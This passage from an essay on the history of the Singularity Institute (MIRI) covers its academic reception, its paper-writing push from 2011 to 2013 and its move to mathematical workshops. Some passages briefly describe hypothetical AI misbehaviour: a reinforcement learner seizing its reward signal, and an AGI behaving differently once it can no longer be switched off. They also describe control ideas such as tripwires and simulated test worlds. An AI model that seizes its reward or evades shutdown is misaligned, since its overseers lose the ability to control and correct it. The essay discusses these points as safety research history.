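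*AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a LessWrong post, quotes the same passage, and readers argued over whether it described Yudkowsky correctly. Russell and Norvig write that the challenge is one of "mechanism design", with "checks and balances" on AI systems as they evolve. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a good outcome. One reader was sure Yudkowsky had never said the difficulty lay in mechanism design. The textbook spends five pages on the subject in an earlier chapter, so the reader concluded that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so. Another reader thought they were just simplifying for students.

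Russell and Norvig also say that nobody can give such a program a fixed utility function, because morals change. They argue that a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky had proposed CEV partly to address this problem, but he still wanted the AI to keep that one goal whenever it changed its own code.

The textbook therefore treats the problem as real and concludes that even a program meant only to play chess needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. It reports some of Yudkowsky's arguments with apparent respect, but it doesn't assess the institute or its research. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls that the people who worried about superhuman AI in 2010 were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He says he became convinced in 2013 that superhuman AI might be the most important question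 facing humanity. He had been interested for much longer. The textbook's first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusions. In 2013 he organised a panel on the effects of AI at IJCAI, a major AI conference. The panel included Sandberg of FHI but nobody from MIRI.

The textbook discusses Yudkowsky's chapter in the Oxford collection, one of his few publications that outside editors had accepted. That fits Muehlhauser's later view of what papers are for, though one example doesn't prove much.

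Chalmers went further into the arguments. He is best known for his work on consciousness, and in 2010 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published his long paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He writes AI for a machine of at least human intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far above us as we are above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

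1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise in Chalmers's argument has an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion, which assumes that each gain in intelligence is large enough to lead to the next. Chalmers then considers how people might give such machines good values, or keep them inside a simulated world while testing them.

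Readers of this paper could see exactly which premise they wanted to reject, which was rarely true of the institute's own writing. Chalmers took the problem seriously and, with reservations, accepted the argument for an intelligence explosion. The institute deserves some credit for the paper, because he wrote that an invitation to its 2009 Summit had spurred him to think further about the subject. Of this evidence, only his praise for the decision theory work concerns the quality of the institute's research, and it comes second-hand, from Shulman. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussions of decision theory called the results up to then "so tenuous" that they mostly helped to clarify the problem.

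The remark by Moshe Looks is also second-hand. Tallinn told Karnofsky that Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had advised AI developers at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right". Looks was a working AI researcher at an important company, so his remark comes closest to what quartz had asked for. But Tallinn didn't report what Yudkowsky was right about. In context it was probably the danger of AGI, so the remark supports the view that the problem is real, and perhaps the arguments for it. Looks also had ties to the institute's circle, having worked on software that became part of Goertzel's OpenCog.

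When Karnofsky said he was struggling to evaluate the institute's team, Tallinn vouched for them as very intelligent people immersed in the right problems. Tallinn had programmed for most of his life, but he was also a donor. He wanted the team to build more tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut an AGI down if it behaved oddly. Karnofsky compared this to trying to design Facebook before the internet existed.

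Evan Williams, who went on to teach philosophy at Purdue, wrote the Rutgers dissertation that credits *Creating Friendly AI*. He discusses Yudkowsky's report at greater length than his other two inspirations, and looks at strategies that would help people reach many different goals, including the ones they would choose under ideal conditions. Williams found Yudkowsky's ideas useful nearly a decade after the institute published them without review, but he used them for ethics, so his dissertation is little evidence of whether Yudkowsky was right about AI.

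### Goertzel and Wang

Some AI researchers read the institute's work closely and rejected it. In an October 2010 essay, Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will very likely cause human extinction. He thought that people who believed such a drastic claim should set out a rigorous argument for it, ideally in an academic paper. He pieced the argument together himself from his reading and from conversations with people at the institute.

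| Step in the argument | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind drawn at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people | Plausible, but nobody builds an AGI by drawing minds at random |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could still go badly wrong | Doubtful, because human values have already changed a great deal |
| Beyond a certain level, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for people to stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person |
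| If nobody has proved the design Friendly, the result will probably be disastrous | Not established, and the proof may not be feasible |

Goertzel agreed that AGI carried serious risks. He wanted to reduce them by building early AGIs, experimenting on them and developing a theory of their ethics from the results. His plan depends on a long enough period when AGIs are advanced enough to be informative but weak enough to control. Even then, a well-behaved AGI may behave differently once people can no longer switch it off.

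The institute's former director of research was building an AGI himself, so he had an obvious interest in rejecting an argument that he should stop. But the institute's safety case was aimed at people like him, and if he couldn't find the argument after working there, a professor with only an hour to look was unlikely to find it.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University with an AGI design of his own, debated Muehlhauser in a dialogue that LessWrong published in 2012. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argued that such a system keeps deriving new goals from its experience, so its designers can't guarantee its later behaviour by choosing its first goals carefully. He thought they would have to educate it, somewhat as parents educate a child, and that no one could prove Friendliness for a really intelligent system.

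Yudkowsky had an answer to the comparison with children, having argued in 2008 that kindness makes a child kind because the child's brain is already built to respond that way, and that a machine's designers would have to supply that machinery. If Wang was right about changing goals, AGI would be harder to make safe and therefore more worrying, and the institute would be looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Neither man could settle this without knowing how an AGI would work, and Wang thought it was too early for a theory of AGI safety for much the same reason.

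Goertzel and Wang were specialists who gave the institute's ideas serious consideration. But AGI research was a small and rather unfashionable part of AI, and both were already interested in the subject. Mainstream researchers mostly said nothing. Some critics outside the field were openly hostile. The essay "The Singularity as Religion", for example, complained that singularity enthusiasts seemed uninterested in writing peer-reviewed papers and compared their work to "cargo cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that has the outward form of science but lacks the substance. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the rat psychologists Feynman was criticising did publish papers.

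### The gap between the institute and machine ethics

Machine ethicists had the most obvious reason of any academics to read the institute's work, but they mostly didn't read it. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2008), one of the field's main books, discusses Friendly AI only briefly. The institute mostly didn't read machine ethicists' work either, as the lack of references in its CEV paper shows.

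Much of this was because machine ethicists and the institute were thinking about different machines. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, for example, wrote a program that advised on whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who had refused treatment. It learned from cases on which ethicists agreed. The health worker could ignore bad advice, and the Andersons could correct the program. The institute was thinking of a machine that nobody could overrule or correct, so good behaviour in familiar cases would prove very little. Many machine ethicists probably saw such a machine as speculation, while people at the institute could find nothing about their problem in a paper on hospital software.

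The institute and machine ethics researchers also published in different places. Muehlhauser thought machine ethics lagged behind Yudkowsky's 2001 report, but researchers in the field had never heard of the report, so they could hardly have learned from it.

In his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser argued that this gap counted in the institute's favour. He was impressed that Russell and Norvig discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro while "completely ignoring" machine ethics, which he called older, more prestigious and vastly larger. But if Russell and Norvig could overlook a whole academic field, their choice of whom to discuss is weaker evidence of quality. It may have depended on whom they happened to have read or met, and Norvig had spoken at the institute's own Summit.

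### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016 Karnofsky had decided that he had misunderstood the experts' silence. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that no academic field had established expertise on the risks of advanced AI. He said the subject mixed technical and social questions and didn't belong to any branch of computer science. He concluded that the experts he had been waiting to hear from did not exist, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

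In his longer account, he writes that he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. He began a brief investigation in January 2014, and by June he guessed that AI researchers were neglecting the problem and had no good reason for confidence.

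The biggest change came with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it. Instead it got much favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving machines goals that match human values. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms convincing. He saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument, and friends told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, who therefore could not have been silently rejecting them for years.

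In early 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, another charity concerned with AI risk, convinced him that there had been no strong hidden counterarguments. Many AI researchers signed the open letter that followed, but its wording was broad, and he didn't regard it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

The later endorsements affected him mainly by ruling out his explanation for why there had been so few. He had other reasons too. As he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, he came to think that agents might be much easier to build than tools, and that people might find it very hard to see how either kind of system reached its conclusions. MIRI had also become better organised. He resolved to put less weight on a lack of expert support and spend more time investigating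 strange ideas that might be important, though he still wouldn't bet on one without investigating it thoroughly.

The institute's supporters could fairly say that it was right about the problem before the experts were paying attention. Its critics could reply that AI researchers started to listen when an Oxford professor made much the same case in a careful book from a university press. Karnofsky's account supports both points but doesn't establish how good MIRI's own research was. Open Philanthropy asked outside specialists to review some of that research that same year.

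## The push for papers, 2011 to 2013

Years before Karnofsky changed his mind, the institute set out to produce the kind of work its critics said was missing. It began by asking donors to fund individual papers. On 23 December 2009 it launched the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, in which five sponsors offered to match donations up to $100,000 in total until the end of February. According to MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), donors could choose which grant proposal to support, and once a proposal was fully funded, the institute would publicly commit to the project. Some of the other projects would go ahead on general funds, but many would not.

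### What the Research Challenge delivered

Each proposal came with a budget. *SIAI Matching Challenge* (Alan, 2009) gives the budget for a paper on anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that you exist to observe anything. The institute assumed that an ordinary conference paper took one person 1.25 months, and that this one would take 50% longer because it covered so many topics. At $2,400 a month for a skilled full-time researcher, 1.9 months of work came to $4,560. Conference fees, a flight and a motel brought the total to $5,960. Anyone who gave at least $1,000 could talk to Salamon about adding a topic of their own.

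The appeal reached its $100,000 goal, but most donors didn't want to choose research topics. A running total in *The last days of the singularity challenge* lists $78,455 of the money under the general fund, and only two papers got specific funding. In December 2010 Kaj Sotala, who had been a visiting fellow that spring and summer, told LessWrong readers that the institute was "finally starting to get its paper-writing machinery into gear".

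One reader had said the Challenge would be a good test of whether the institute could make progress. In June 2011 someone asked what had happened to the papers, and Shulman went through them.

| Planned work | State in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| Containing a superintelligence | A conference accepted a paper, but the conference never took place |
| Brain emulation and AGI | Late; Shulman and Sandberg had given talks and sent a paper to a journal |
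| Collective action problems and AI risk | A submission to a Springer book |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | The outside author never delivered, and a replacement hadn't finished |
| The coherence of human goals | A paper at the AGI-10 conference |
| Software minds and economic growth | A short paper at ECAP, but no journal article |
| Questions and answers on the Singularity | Online in some form |
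| Introductory web pages | One for academics was up |

Two older papers that donors had funded before the Challenge had no confirmed venue because the special issue of *Minds and Machines* they were meant for had fallen through. Shulman blamed a "substantial planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long one's projects will take. The institute had thought it would be much easier to get skilled people to make progress as visiting fellows. He also said its plans for reporting to donors had "failed badly".

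Some of this was bad luck, and the institute had formally committed only to the projects that donors had fully funded. But fifteen months after the appeal closed, none of the planned papers had appeared in a journal. The budgets assumed a skilled researcher working full time, while visiting fellows stayed between a week and three months, which helps explain the delay. A fellow who came for a month would leave before even an ordinary conference paper was ready, and someone else would have to take it over.

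### Thirty or forty papers waiting for an author

Muehlhauser, still an intern, spent more than a hundred hours working with the rest of the staff on the strategic plan of August 2011. The Singularity Institute put public-facing research first among its four priorities for the next year or so, ahead of fundraising, better management and the Summit. If donations stayed level, it would add four to eight research associates. With another $500,000, it would hire two full-time researchers, offer large prizes for solving problems, bring in professors on sabbatical, and run workshops and a summer programme for students who did well in mathematics competitions.

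The plan has no target number of papers and no deadlines, which is why Karnofsky later found it so vague that the institute could not fail to meet it. In the discussion under *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a staff member mentioned a more specific internal roadmap of papers that would set out the institute's standard arguments and answer many public objections. One donor in the discussion had been so disappointed by the GiveWell interviews that they didn't plan to give again, but sent another $500 after reading the plan.

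Muehlhauser thought 30 to 40 papers still needed an author, and in December 2011 he said of them that "the conceptual work has been done". At the Challenge's standard rate, forty conference papers would take one person 50 months and cost $120,000, or $176,000 with travel. A charity that had spent over $600,000 in 2010 could afford this, at least over a few years. The institute was short of writers, and had just lost one when Muehlhauser's promotion took him off the research team.

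Replying to a critic under the video, Muehlhauser named several papers that he was writing or planning and said that only one of them, on open problems in Friendly AI, "could constitute significant research progress". He called the rest "platform" documents, for other people to build on. The institute also had a financial reason to start with such surveys, because people who could write them cost less than people who could solve problems in decision theory.

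### Associates, remote researchers and Oxford co-authors

The cheapest way for the institute to get more papers was to recruit people who would write them without a salary. Its research associates had other jobs or were students. According to *The singularity institute is expanding its research program*, the institute paid for them to travel to conferences where they presented relevant work, but couldn't support them full time. It added about half a dozen associates between August 2011 and July 2012, which met its target.

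Daniel Dewey was the most productive of them at first. His paper "Learning What to Value" went through peer review for AGI-11, a small annual conference on AGI, in 2011. Dewey was concerned with reinforcement learners. If a very capable one can get more reward by taking control of the reward signal than by doing what its designers want, it will take control of the signal. He proposed a "value learner", which doesn't know at the start what it should value and treats the question as something to find out. In a simplified form, it chooses the action

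$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible course of events, $U$ is a utility function that might be the right one, and $P(U \mid h)$ is how likely $U$ is to be right given everything that happens in $h$. The agent no longer gains by seizing a reward signal, because the signal isn't its goal. But somebody still has to specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function, and that is most of the original problem. Even so, the proposal was definite and used AI researchers' own notation, so they could criticise it without first working out what the author meant.

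Joshua Fox, another associate, wrote about safety engineering with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Vladimir Slepnev worked on decision theory, mostly on LessWrong, and by the summer of 2012 he was turning one result into a paper. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced four more associates:

- Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student at the University of Vienna
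- Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate who had worked with the institute on and off since 2007
- Mihály Barasz, who had a master's degree in mathematics and worked at Google
- Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison with a doctorate in computer science

The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on safe AGI designs or goals at AGI-12, held in Oxford in December 2012, or at the conference's special track on the effects of AGI. It gave the prize to Hibbard's "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", which proposes a system that first learns a model of its surroundings and only then starts acting on its goals. Hibbard had criticised the idea of Friendly AI, so the institute was at least willing to reward a critic. However, the jury came from its own staff, so the award does not show what outsiders thought of the subject.

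Remote researchers earned at least $14 an hour. Full-time work at that rate would pay about $2,430 a month, almost exactly the Challenge's monthly budget for a skilled researcher. Over a year it would come to about $29,000, which was $7,000 less than Salamon had been earning. The researchers worked from home for at least 20 hours a week, searching the literature, criticising studies and summarising what they found. According to the advertisement, age and credentials were irrelevant and "only the product matters". Muehlhauser first tested applicants with an unpaid literature review, but later decided that it took too long and had put off capable people. He checked the hours researchers claimed by looking for changes in their shared documents.

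The institute had hired about a dozen remote researchers by July 2012, according to MIRI (2012). Not all of them were working towards papers on AI. The advertisement listed psychology and technological forecasting as well as AI and existential risk, and an early test question was what research on habit change could contribute to rationality training. The institute also hired people to convert old papers to a new template designed by Dewey, and offered $15 an hour to someone who could finish Muehlhauser's guide to decision theory. The MIRI newsletter reported that staff had checked every reference in the reformatted papers by hand. This work was useful, but the template also made a technical report from 2001 look much like a refereed article from 2012.

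Sotala was the scheme's clearest success. He worked full time on papers as a remote researcher, and the institute made him a research fellow in late 2012. A year of his drafts would be far better evidence of his ability than his degree.

The staff also wrote with people at Oxford. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) lists Shulman as working on one paper with Armstrong and another with Bostrom. Yudkowsky wrote a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI with Bostrom, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote a short article on Friendly AI for *Think*, a philosophy magazine for general readers. In March 2011 Muehlhauser had advised anyone not well known in the field to find a co-author who was, and the institute now did this repeatedly. The shared authorship makes the papers harder to use as evidence about the institute, because an outsider can't tell which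 ideas came from its staff and which from Oxford.

### The Springer chapters

The best-known papers of this period were two chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection from the academic publisher Springer. Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" began as *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract by Salamon and Bostrom from January 2011. Salamon and Bostrom proposed to set out what would make an intelligence explosion plausible, what evidence there was for it and why it mattered. Muehlhauser replaced Bostrom as co-author for the full chapter.

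The chapter argues that there is a substantial chance that people will build human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, an intelligence explosion will probably produce machines far more intelligent than people. It also argues that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could do enormous good.

On the first claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon consider what might slow progress, such as hardware that stops getting cheaper or a shortage of easy discoveries, and what might speed it up, such as larger datasets and better neuroscience. They don't give a date. For the second, they list advantages that a digital mind would have over a brain. It can run on more hardware, its designers can edit it, and it can copy itself as often as there are computers to hold the copies. The ability to copy itself supports the argument particularly well, because it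 doesn't require the machine to be cleverer than a person. For example, a company with one program as good as its best engineer could soon have ten thousand copies of it.

These arguments were familiar to anyone who had read LessWrong, but an outsider could now find them in one place, in order and with references. Goertzel had looked for such a document in 2010 and had to piece the argument together himself. Muehlhauser posted a version in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* while the book's referees were still reading the paper, and one reader called it one of the "clearest, best argued, and most-sticking-to-the-point" papers on the subject.

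In "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", Muehlhauser and Helm ask what goals to give a machine that nobody can stop. They imagine an all-powerful genie that carries out its instructions exactly, and try out moral theories as instructions. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie may replace people with something that feels more pleasure for the same mass. Muehlhauser and Helm then cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people have little insight into what they value and that their values don't reduce to a simple rule. They end by recommending theories that define value by what people would want under ideal conditions.

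The paper's argument is close to Yudkowsky's case for CEV, and the paper is roughly what Muehlhauser had described when he imagined rewriting CEV for a journal. It uses philosophers' vocabulary and cites their work, so a philosopher could see where the proposal fit in the field, and it uses experiments in place of Yudkowsky's appeals to intuition. But it recommends a family of theories without choosing among them, and it leaves out the hardest part, which is how to extract the right values from an actual person.

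Both chapters passed the book's peer review, and most of its main chapters are followed by a short critical response. Robin Hanson replied to Muehlhauser and Salamon that their worries had little to do with how artificial or intelligent our descendants will be. He argued that the trouble comes from rapid change, which makes each generation differ more from the one before and so creates more conflict between them. The institute's technical reports had never included a serious objection like this after the text.

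### The study of AI predictions

The third paper, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), was new research. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter at the institute had searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala used these to examine whether experts were any good at predicting AI.

They first gave reasons to expect that experts would not be good at predicting human-level AI. Research on expertise suggests that people develop good judgement on repetitive tasks where they quickly find out whether they were right. Human-level AI has never existed, and anyone predicting it will probably wait decades to find out whether they were right.

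Armstrong then reduced each prediction to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a source reported many experts' opinions, he took the median expert. A survey of dozens of researchers therefore counted as one prediction, the same as a journalist's guess. The two authors tested three ideas against the data:

- Forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this. Of 55 predictions where the authors could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.
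- AI is always about twenty years away. The data gave this some support, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.
- Experts predict differently from everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of it. Among non-experts, 13 of 33 predictions (39%) fell in the same range. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed looked much the same.

The paper was peer reviewed for the proceedings of Beyond AI, a conference at the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen. More than three years later, Katja Grace, who ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the paper's comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet. She had noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong had apparently used a column recording how each person made the prediction,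 and had taken "expert authority" to mean the person was an expert. So an AI researcher who gave an argument or a model went into the non-expert group. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups.

Even with the right labels, 95 predictions were too few to show that the two groups were alike. If about 36% of all the predictions fall in the range, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

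$$\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{62} + \tfrac{1}{33}\right)} \approx 0.10$$

The observed gap was about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 10 points, so the data were compatible with a true gap of 20 points in the same direction.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the paper's main conclusion survived because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had still failed, and the psychology of expertise hadn't changed. He is mostly right, though the paper's abstract had featured the result that the correction overturned. Armstrong redid the comparison with four groups and found that they no longer looked the same, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither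 researchers nor futurists.

The episode doesn't much favour either side of the earlier argument about refereeing. The referees hadn't opened the spreadsheet containing the mistake, and referees usually miss errors in such cases. Grace could find it only because Armstrong and Sotala had put their data online and asked readers to try their own estimates. Sotala also saw this as a reason to share data. None of the institute's earlier papers had contained a dataset to check.

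### Counting the papers of 2012

In July 2012 Muehlhauser reviewed the strategic plan point by point on LessWrong. He thought the institute had done "exceptionally well" at writing for academics, and claimed that it had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined. At the time this was partly a forecast. The institute had a list of eight publications for 2012, but four of them slipped into 2013 or later, including the two Springer chapters by its own staff and the handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Four others took their place, so the final list also had eight:

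| Work | Authors | Where it appeared | Tie to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence? | Shulman, Bostrom | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Shulman was on the staff |
| Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds | Sotala | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Remote researcher, later research fellow |
| Coalescing Minds | Sotala, Valpola | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | As above |
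| How We're Predicting AI | Armstrong, Sotala | Beyond AI proceedings | As above |
| Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence | Yampolskiy, Fox | *Topoi* | Fox was an associate |
| A Representation Theorem for Decisions About Causal Models | Dewey | AGI-12 proceedings | Associate |
| Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors | Hibbard | AGI-12 proceedings | Associate from December 2012 |
| Decision Support for Safe AI Design | Hibbard | AGI-12 proceedings | Associate from December 2012 |

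The institute compared these eight with five earlier works: Yudkowsky's three book chapters and one AGI-11 paper each by Dewey and Yudkowsky. On that count the claim is true. It is still true without Hibbard's two papers, which he wrote before he became an associate, but only by six to five. If only works by staff members are included, the count is tied at four each, and three of the four from 2012 are Sotala's.

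But the list of earlier works leaves out all nine papers that the institute's researchers had given at ECAP and its Asia-Pacific counterpart, perhaps because Muehlhauser thought nobody had refereed them closely enough. If they count, the earlier total rises from five to fourteen, and the claim is false. The editors' dating of the Springer book would also allow the three chapters by associates and staff to count as 2012 publications. Even then, the 2012 total would be only eleven, and the claim would still be false.

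The change in the kind of publication is more impressive than the total. The institute published no journal articles in its first eleven years and four in 2012. In their article, Shulman and Bostrom examine the common argument that AI can't be too hard to build, since blind evolution produced human intelligence. They point out that only intelligent creatures could observe that evolution had succeeded, so its success may be weaker evidence than it seems. A referee could test an argument like this, and a philosopher who didn't care about the Singularity might still find it interesting.

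None of the eight papers is by Yudkowsky, Salamon or Muehlhauser. This is partly due to publication delays, and Yudkowsky was only then returning to AI after what MIRI called a long hiatus. Still, most came from people who were new, part-time or unsalaried.

### Friendly venues and familiar ideas

A critic could answer that the institute had found easier places to publish, and there is some truth in this. Goertzel, its former director of research, had founded the AGI conferences and helped edit the proceedings of AGI-12, which FHI hosted. He was also a guest editor of the issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* that carried Sotala's two articles. *Singularity Hypotheses* was a book about the Singularity, so its editors were unlikely to reject a chapter because the subject sounded weird.

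These people did not simply defer to the institute, though. Goertzel had publicly rejected its central argument, and the Springer editors gave sceptics their own section. Academics who praised *Singularity Hypotheses* on the editors' site for the book included Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist in Canberra, who wrote that the Singularity had finally become an acceptable topic. Editors choose such comments to sell books, but these included one from David Wood, a technology executive, who thought the contributors often talked past each other and that the field was "not yet born".

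The absence of mainstream AI venues is harder to defend. None of the eight papers appeared at a major AI or machine learning conference or in a leading journal in the field. Such venues mostly publish experiments, algorithms or theorems, and the institute's surveys contained none of these. Dewey's and Hibbard's papers were closer to that kind of work, but they went to a conference whose audience already cared about AGI. One LessWrong commenter had described the purpose of papers as convincing as many researchers as possible per dollar. The commenter said that some people need only a few blog posts and others need years of friendship with someone who cares, but that a large group in between would be convinced by seeing many good papers by different authors in machine learning and computer science journals. On that account, the institute was still not reaching the readers it most wanted.

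Muehlhauser said he wanted certain people to find the institute credible enough to read, and didn't care about its average prestige among academics. A book chapter with proper references might be enough for those people.

In June 2012, Alyssa Vance observed that most of the institute's recent papers were neither empirical nor mathematical, and compared them to informal essays. Another reader hoped for mathematical results, which seemed to him the only way to make real progress towards a provably friendly AI. The study of predictions and the AGI-12 papers came out later that year and partly addressed Vance's criticism. But the two Springer chapters mostly restated old ideas, as Muehlhauser had said they would. That is a fair objection only if the institute offers them as discoveries rather than explanations. Goertzel and Karnofsky had both asked for the arguments in a clear form, and referees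 can't review arguments that exist only in emails and conversations.

The Singularity Institute sometimes blurred the difference between refereed and unrefereed work. In its December 2012 newsletter, it told donors that it had published more than 30 research papers and "dozens more original research articles" on LessWrong. Its list of original LessWrong research had over 50 entries, some of them good work in decision theory and logic. A donor who read these totals quickly would not learn that referees had reviewed only a minority of the items.

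### Goals the institute missed

In the July 2012 newsletter, MIRI staff said they had achieved most of the plan's near-term goals. But in his longer review, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute was "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be", largely because it had put so much effort into launching CFAR, the separate organisation for rationality training.

The institute had planned to estimate the current level of risk from AI, and he admitted that it hadn't done much of this. Salamon was working on a simple computer model, but the institute had no money to hire someone to continue his own series on AI strategy. It had also planned to solve problems in Friendly AI theory, though he had never expected it to manage that by the end of 2012. The staff had not applied for any grants, because he thought the organisation needed more repair first. Yudkowsky's books on rationality were on hold, and the institute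 had engaged another author to work on them. One donor never paid a promised $46,000, which would have paid for seven or eight papers at the Challenge's prices.

The list of open problems in Friendly AI was also late. It was the only planned paper that Muehlhauser thought might count as real progress. He had published an informal outline and said that Yudkowsky would begin a fuller series in late August. In late September a reader asked whether the series was still coming.

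Much of the research was also never published. In its progress report for December 2011, MIRI listed unpublished work from that month on more than ten subjects, from population ethics to nuclear war, and said that most of its research took one to three years to appear in a paper, "if ever". This is common at research institutes, as the institute said, but its handful of researchers could not cover so many subjects and also finish thirty or forty papers.

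In December 2012 Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of movement-building had been "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", and that the institute would spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013. He no longer used "research" to mean mainly surveys. A month earlier, four people had spent a week at the institute's Berkeley office working on a single mathematical problem.

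## The move to mathematical workshops

The four people at the week-long workshop in Berkeley were Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Barasz and Paul Christiano, a student at the University of California, Berkeley. Christiano arrived with an idea about how a mathematical system might describe its own beliefs without contradicting itself. Yudkowsky later wrote that they spent the week proving that successive versions of the idea couldn't work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work. The institute had intended the workshop as an experiment, and within five months it had made such workshops its main way of doing research.

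### What the institute gave up

In April 2013, MIRI (2013) explained its plans for the year and wrote that it had narrowed its work from three activities to research alone. Singularity University now owned the Summit, though the institute still helped to produce it, and CFAR had taken over rationality training. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, the institute had also decided to put much less effort into public outreach and to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

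The institute said it was cutting outreach because doing more might not achieve much, and because FHI and a new centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge were now doing the same job with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". Critics had pointed out this lack of prestige for years, and the institute now treated it as a reason to leave persuasion to others.

The institute also cut back on the explanatory papers it had spent two years producing. It still thought they had been very useful, but mainly because people read them on its website or received them from staff, rather than because many academics found them in journals or books. With a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy and a book by Bostrom on the way, it expected little from further papers of this kind. Papers already in progress continued to appear. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014)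 lists four chapters in the Springer book and four papers aimed at journals, two of which had been published in journals.

Research on strategy, such as how AI might develop and what could be done about it, was valuable but hard to buy. Few people could do it well, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the earlier analysis existed only in conversations. Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy research, but it would take less than half of the budget.

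The rest was Friendly AI research proper, which the institute divided into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". Philosophy problems were those that nobody yet knew how to state clearly, such as how to extrapolate human values, the subject of CEV. The institute hoped these would eventually become math problems, just as Claude Shannon had turned the vague notion of information into a measurable quantity. For 2013 it planned to work mostly on problems that could already be stated clearly.

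The institute also expected mathematical work to attract attention more easily. Readers of a paper on AI strategy have to accept several disputed assumptions before they start, whereas a mathematician may enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring what it's for. As evidence, the institute said that Tim Gowers, founder of the Polymath Project, had read and commented on the institute's first result within hours. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters the same story as a sign of how much faster mathematics gained "academic traction".

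The move to mathematical workshops was a sensible response to years of being ignored, but it had two drawbacks. If mathematicians will work on a problem whether or not it matters for AI, their interest isn't evidence that it does. And by choosing problems that people could already state, the institute postponed the question of what a machine's goals should be, which its critics in philosophy knew most about.

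Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records a discussion in October 2013 in which Karnofsky asked about this. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". The strategy was to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems and to find the money to pay them. Workshops were the tactic, and CFAR could build the community.

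### The workshops of 2012 and 2013

The institute held six workshops in fourteen months. The dates and numbers below come from MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

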